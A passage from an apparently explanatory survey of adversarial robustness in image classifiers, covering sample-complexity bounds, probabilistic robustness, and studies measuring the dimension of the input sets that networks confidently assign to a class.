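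| Barely separated classes with a flat boundary (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | 1 | d | d |
| Cube corners with random labels (Prach and Lampert) | 1 | 2^d | 2^d |

Robust learning never needs more data than the general bound, and in the last two rows it needs about that much. The gap in each row arises because ordinary learning needs far less data than the worst case.

The last row also shows how robust learning can still need exponentially more data. For ordinary learning, a class with v = 1 that uses only the tiny last coordinate is enough. A class that contains the robust classifiers for every labelling of the corners has v = 2^(d−1), or about 4.2 million for d = 23. The theorem guarantees that robustness needs no extra data for a fixed class, but robustness may require a much richer class.

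If we assume only that the classes of images are well separated, the required v can be exponential in the intrinsic dimension k. Suppose the images fill a k-dimensional cube of side 1, and images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, as Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. Five points fit along each axis at that spacing, so the cube holds a grid of 5^k points. Every labelling of the grid satisfies the separation assumption, so a set of classifiers that includes a robust one for each labelling has v of at least 5^k, or about 10^14 for k = 20. Li and colleagues used a similar argument to show that networks may have to be exponentially large.

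The general bound is then exponential in k, but so is the bound for ordinary learning with the same class. Attributing the growth to robustness would require showing that a much smaller class is enough for accuracy on unaltered photographs but not for robustness. Nobody has determined how rich a class must be to contain a robust classifier for photographs.

The VC dimension of the networks is little help in predicting how many photographs they need. For ReLU networks it is usually at least as large as the number of parameters, and the leading CIFAR-10 networks have millions. The bound v/α is then far above 50,000 even for ordinary learning, yet ordinary networks reach about 95% clean accuracy with 50,000 photographs. Photographs are evidently much easier than the worst case for ordinary learning, but the theorem does not establish how much easier they are for robust learning.

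### Tolerating a small share of the perturbations

Requiring less robustness can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) counts an image as a failure only if the classifier is wrong on more than a chosen share ρ of the changes in its ball, such as 1%. All changes are usually treated as equally likely.

For any small share ρ₀, there is a class for which full robustness takes on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) examples, while tolerating errors on a share ρ₀ of the changes takes only a constant number, as in ordinary learning. If ρ₀ is one in a million, the logarithm is about 20. The gap grows without limit as ρ₀ shrinks, but it applies only to learners that output a classifier from the class. The VC dimension of these classes stays bounded, because ordinary learning of them takes a constant number of examples. The 2026 results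 therefore imply that bagging can also reach full robustness with a constant number of examples.

Tolerance does not always make proper learning possible. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that for every ρ below 1 there is a class with v = 1 that no proper learner can learn, even if a classifier may be wrong on a share ρ of each ball. They adapt the hidden flaws by making every classifier wrong on exactly that share, so any additional flaw, however small, puts a classifier over the limit.

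They also prove that about v/(ρ²α²) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for robust minimization if the learner's classifier may fail on a share ρ of the changes while the best classifier in the class has to resist all of them. With ρ at 1%, this is 10,000 times the v/α² that bagging needs for full robustness.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, instead relax the size of the ball by comparing the learner with the best classifier under a slightly stronger attack than the one the learner has to resist. This gave much better bounds than the 2019 result. But according to Montasser, the best bound of this kind before 2026 still grew with the ambient dimension, and bagging removes that dependence without any tolerance.

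Robey and colleagues also trained networks for probabilistic robustness on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent for changes of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Training | Unaltered images | Correct on at least 99% of random changes | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistic, with ρ chosen by validation | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

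The probabilistic method kept nearly all of its ordinary accuracy and did best on random changes, but PGD attacks succeeded against it on more than 99% of the test images. Probabilistic robustness is therefore a reasonable goal when changes are random, but it offers almost no protection against someone who searches for the worst change.

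## The dimension of what networks accept as a class, 2026

The intrinsic dimension k describes photographs, but whether an attack succeeds depends on how a network classifies pictures that are not photographs. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed that what matters is the dimension of the set of all inputs a network confidently assigns to a class. For "cat", this set includes cat photographs and any static that the network labels "cat" with high probability. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold, though it need not strictly be a manifold. A plainer name is "accepted set".

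If the set of images a network accepts as "cat" extends in nearly every direction of pixel space, it may pass close to every picture, including photographs of dogs. A small change to a photograph of a dog can then make the network accept it as a "cat". On this view, a network cannot be robust until its accepted sets have about as few dimensions as the sets of pictures people recognise.

### Sampling the accepted set

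Salvatore and colleagues collected members of an accepted set as follows:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of the class's probability with respect to the pixels, and take a step in that direction.
3. Clip every value back to between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability passes a threshold, and keep the resulting image.

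They repeated this up to a million times for a class and measured the collection's dimension with the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour method. The two methods gave about 10 and 24 for CIFAR-10 photographs of one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio of an accepted set was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class.

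Salvatore and colleagues also sampled CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a written description. The pictures it accepted as "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, as did those it accepted for a string of random letters. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, they call the mismatch between networks and people exponential.

### The ellipsoid model

To link dimension to distance, they model the accepted set as a filled ellipsoid with a dimensions, centred at a random point of the cube of all images. Each coordinate of a random image differs from that centre with variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. In the d − a directions that the ellipsoid lacks, nothing reduces this difference. In its own a directions, the typical difference is √(a/6), and the ellipsoid's average radius R covers part of it:

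expected squared distance ≈ (d − a)/6 + ( max{ 0, √(a/6) − R } )²

If the ellipsoid is as spread out along each of its directions as random images are, R = √(a/12). For d = 3,072, the squared distance is then about 509 when a = 20, 283 when a = 1,500, and 46 when a = 3,060.

The model gives the right trend but the wrong scale. A squared distance of 46 is a distance of 6.8, while an attack that changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74. An attacker starting from a typical random image could not reach even the largest ellipsoid in this example.

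In the model, dimension alone also does not determine distance. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of only 1 has an expected squared distance of about 468, nearly as large as that of the 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

### Eighteen networks

If the proposal is right, more robust networks should have accepted sets with fewer dimensions, and random images should be farther from those sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, none of them trained to reduce this dimension. Both measures of dimension, the participation ratio and the two-neighbour estimate, fell clearly as robust accuracy rose. The average squared distance from a random image was close to zero for the sets with the most dimensions and about 600 for those with the fewest. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

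The table gives examples from four of the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Participation ratio of accepted sets | Appearance of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,060 | noise |
| 43.21 | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | noise |
| 60.04 | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | recognisable for these two classes |
| 71.07 | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | recognisable for these three classes |

Averaged over the ten classes, the sets of images that the most robust networks accepted still had a participation ratio of about 250 and a two-neighbour dimension estimate of about 150. Most of these images still looked like noise. The directions in which the sets varied most matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

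The two-neighbour estimates are lower bounds because they were still rising at a million samples, roughly with the logarithm of the sample size. The participation ratio had levelled off for the CIFAR-10 networks but not for the ordinary ImageNet network. Salvatore and colleagues expect the ranking of the networks to hold with more samples, which is plausible because the ranking was stable at every sample size they tried.

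### How much of the result is the starting noise

For ordinary networks, the participation ratio mostly reflects the random noise the search started from, because the search moved that noise too little to change its dimension much. A collection of n images with d independent random pixel values has a participation ratio of about d / (1 + d/n). For a million images, this is about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and 131,000 at ImageNet's, almost exactly the figures for the ordinary networks.

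If so, starting from single-colour images should give a participation ratio near 3, because they differ only in their amounts of red, green and blue. An informal test gave a ratio of about 3 and a two-neighbour estimate of about 13. So neither 3 nor 3,060 is a property of the accepted set alone.

The short search still shows that almost any noise image has a close neighbour that the network confidently classifies as a cat. But it also makes the two predictions less independent than they look, because samples that the network accepts after a tiny change keep the dimension of noise, while a longer search lets the network's gradients reshape them. Short distances and high dimensions would therefore be linked even if the accepted sets had quite different shapes.

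The distances are upper bounds, because gradient ascent may not stop at the nearest accepted image. The figure of 600 is larger than 512, the average squared distance between two random images. Salvatore and colleagues found that starting from photographs instead of noise gave similar, slightly shorter distances, at least for the truck class.

### Dimension and volume

A set of images can have full dimension and come close to every image while filling almost no volume. One example is the set of all images whose first pixel value is within 0.0005 of a multiple of 0.1. This set varies in all 3,072 directions, and no image is more than 0.05 from it, but it fills only 1% of the cube. Reducing the 0.0005 margin would shrink the volume further without lowering the dimension.

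*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) is one of the works that take adversarial examples to be rare. It argues that if they filled much of the space around an image, adding random noise a few times would produce one. The set of images a network accepts as a class could therefore pass near every photograph without containing exponentially more images than people accept. Salvatore and colleagues measured dimension and distance but not volume.

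The human side of the comparison has a similar problem, because the figures of 10 and 24 describe photographs, while the networks' figures describe every image they accept. People also accept a cat photograph with slight noise added, and the set of all such pictures has the full 3,072 dimensions. Pope and colleagues' estimates for noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, 136 to 197, are about the same as the figures for the most robust networks.

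The participation ratio is less sensitive to slight noise, but strong noise also raises it. If photographs fill the middle quarter of the frame and random noise fills the rest, the ratio is roughly 250, assuming typical contrast. People would still recognise many of these pictures. The gap between people and the most robust networks may therefore be much smaller than it appears from the figures, and nobody has used the same method to sample what people accept.

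### Correlation and cause

Robust accuracy depends only on which class a network ranks first, while the accepted set also depends on the network's confidence. Multiplying the network's outputs by a positive constant before they become probabilities doesn't change which class ranks first, so robust accuracy stays the same, but the accepted set grows or shrinks.

The ImageNet tests used a confidence threshold of 80%. Ordinary networks often give 85% or more to photographs they classify correctly, but robust networks typically give 60% to 70%. A robust network's accepted set therefore leaves out many photographs it classifies correctly, and the fixed threshold may account for some of the set's smaller dimension.

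The networks also differ in design, training method and amount of data, so the correlation can't show that lowering the dimension makes a network robust. Adversarial training might cause both the lower dimension and the robustness. The direction of the networks' gradients could also explain the recognisable horses and dogs. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, found that robust networks resist changes off the sheet of natural images better than changes along it, and showed that this makes their gradients point roughly along the sheet. Gradient ascent on such a network would tend to produce something like a horse whatever the dimension of the accepted set.

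### Other ways to measure the same region

In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) avoided the noisy start by taking random flat slices of image space that each passed through a training photograph of another class. They searched each slice for an image that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% probability. Two flat spaces placed at random usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least d, so the dimension of the set the network accepts as the target class is d minus the dimension of the smallest slice that reliably succeeds. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, which puts the accepted sets above 3,000 dimensions.

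This supports the claim that accepted sets are easy to reach from photographs, but the "dimension" in this method also depends on a set's size and its distance from the photograph. A solid ball whose radius is half its distance from the photograph counts as about d/4 dimensions, or 768, although it extends in all 3,072.

The trends also differed. Among the networks Fort and colleagues tested, those more robust to random noise and to corruptions such as blur had accepted sets with more dimensions. Averaging the probabilities of several networks improved accuracy but reduced the dimension of the accepted set. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because resisting blur is different from resisting an attacker. But together they show that an accepted set with fewer dimensions does not make a network better or more robust in every sense.

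In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs. For each one, they found the shortest change that altered the network's answer, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction, and random directions between the chosen ones usually reached a boundary at a similar distance. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter.

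These measurements fit the idea that errors lie close to photographs in many directions at once. But they cover only 50 of 3,072 directions, and finding a boundary does not show how much volume lies behind it.

### Why ordinary training leaves these directions open

Two earlier lines of work explain how networks could become sensitive to directions in which photographs do not vary. Haldar and colleagues proved a theorem about clusters of data, each lying on a k-dimensional sheet in d-dimensional space and moved by its own random shift, which points partly off the sheet. Once training converges, the weights of each unit in a two-layer network are a weighted sum of training examples, so they contain part of these shifts. On unaltered data, that part adds nearly the same constant for every example in a cluster and does no harm, but an attacker can change the network's answer by moving an example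 along it.

If τ is the typical size of the shift in each coordinate, an ℓ∞ attack succeeds at a size of at most order

k · √(log(d − k)) / ( τ · (d − k) )

The proof allows τ to be about √(k/d). At that value, quadrupling the number of pixels roughly halves the bound, ignoring the logarithm. The theorem also assumes that the cluster centres are nearly at right angles, so it is a simplified account of photographs.

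Haldar and colleagues tested the idea by adding grey borders to MNIST digits, which adds pixels but no information. Networks trained on the larger pictures were easier to attack in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at 64 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31, and accuracy was about 99% at each size, but the networks trained on larger pictures were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. Part of that effect comes from the norm, since the same ℓ∞ limit allows a change up to five times as large in the ℓ2 norm at the larger size.

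Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trace the problem to networks' initial weights. Engineers usually give the initial weights of a unit with d inputs a typical size of 1/√d, to keep its output in a reasonable range. By Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for linear classifiers, an ℓ∞ attack then shifts the output by about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth occurs at the start of training in a wide class of deep networks, almost regardless of their design.

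To test whether gradients still grow with the input dimension d after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. After ordinary training, the gradients grew in proportion to √d, which rises eightfold over this range. Strong enough adversarial training removed the growth. Shafahi and colleagues had proved that copying pixels leaves the best achievable ℓ∞ robustness unchanged, so the extra vulnerability must come from the trained networks, not the images.

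### Whether more images can close them

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe directions that lead off the sheet, and ordinary training on more photographs does not directly teach a network to ignore them. Fort and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the sets the networks accepted as a class gained dimensions as the training set grew.

Adversarial training does supply pictures off the sheet. Haldar and colleagues suggest that this explains its need for data, since the attacked pictures fill all d dimensions and a representative sample of that many dimensions takes many more observations. But an attack can make new pictures from the same photograph, whose label is already known, and it searches for the most harmful direction instead of sampling them all. Training may therefore need many attacked pictures without needing a correspondingly large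 number of photographs.

The enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs provide some evidence for this. At 256 pixels a side, they have 193,536 more directions off the sheet than the originals, but adversarial training on the same number of photographs reached about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size. The evidence is limited because differences between copied pixels are easy to ignore and the attacks were tiny, at 0.08% of the pixel range.

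Photographs still matter because the network has to ignore these directions around new photographs too. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were much larger on test photographs than on training ones, and that the difference grew during training. They suggest that away from the training images, networks drift back towards the sensitivity they had before training. More photographs could reduce this gap, but so could a network design that is less sensitive initially. The number of photographs needed depends on how much of what the network learns around one photograph carries over to others, which the dimension of the accepted set does not measure.

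Rejecting noise far from any photograph is a separate task that needs no extra photographs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that networks of ReLU units are almost always highly confident far from their training data. Their method, which is similar to adversarial training, greatly reduced this confidence without raising the test error. Training on random noise alone would take many samples to cover the space, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), so the method searches around each noise image for the point where the network is most confident.

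That method could also test whether dimension is the cause. If it shrank the accepted sets of an ordinary network but left attacks on photographs just as successful, a low dimension would not be enough for robustness. One could isolate the effect of data by measuring the accepted sets of the networks that Wang and colleagues trained with the same design on different numbers of generated pictures. The comparison of 18 networks cannot answer either question, because their training methods, designs and data all vary together.
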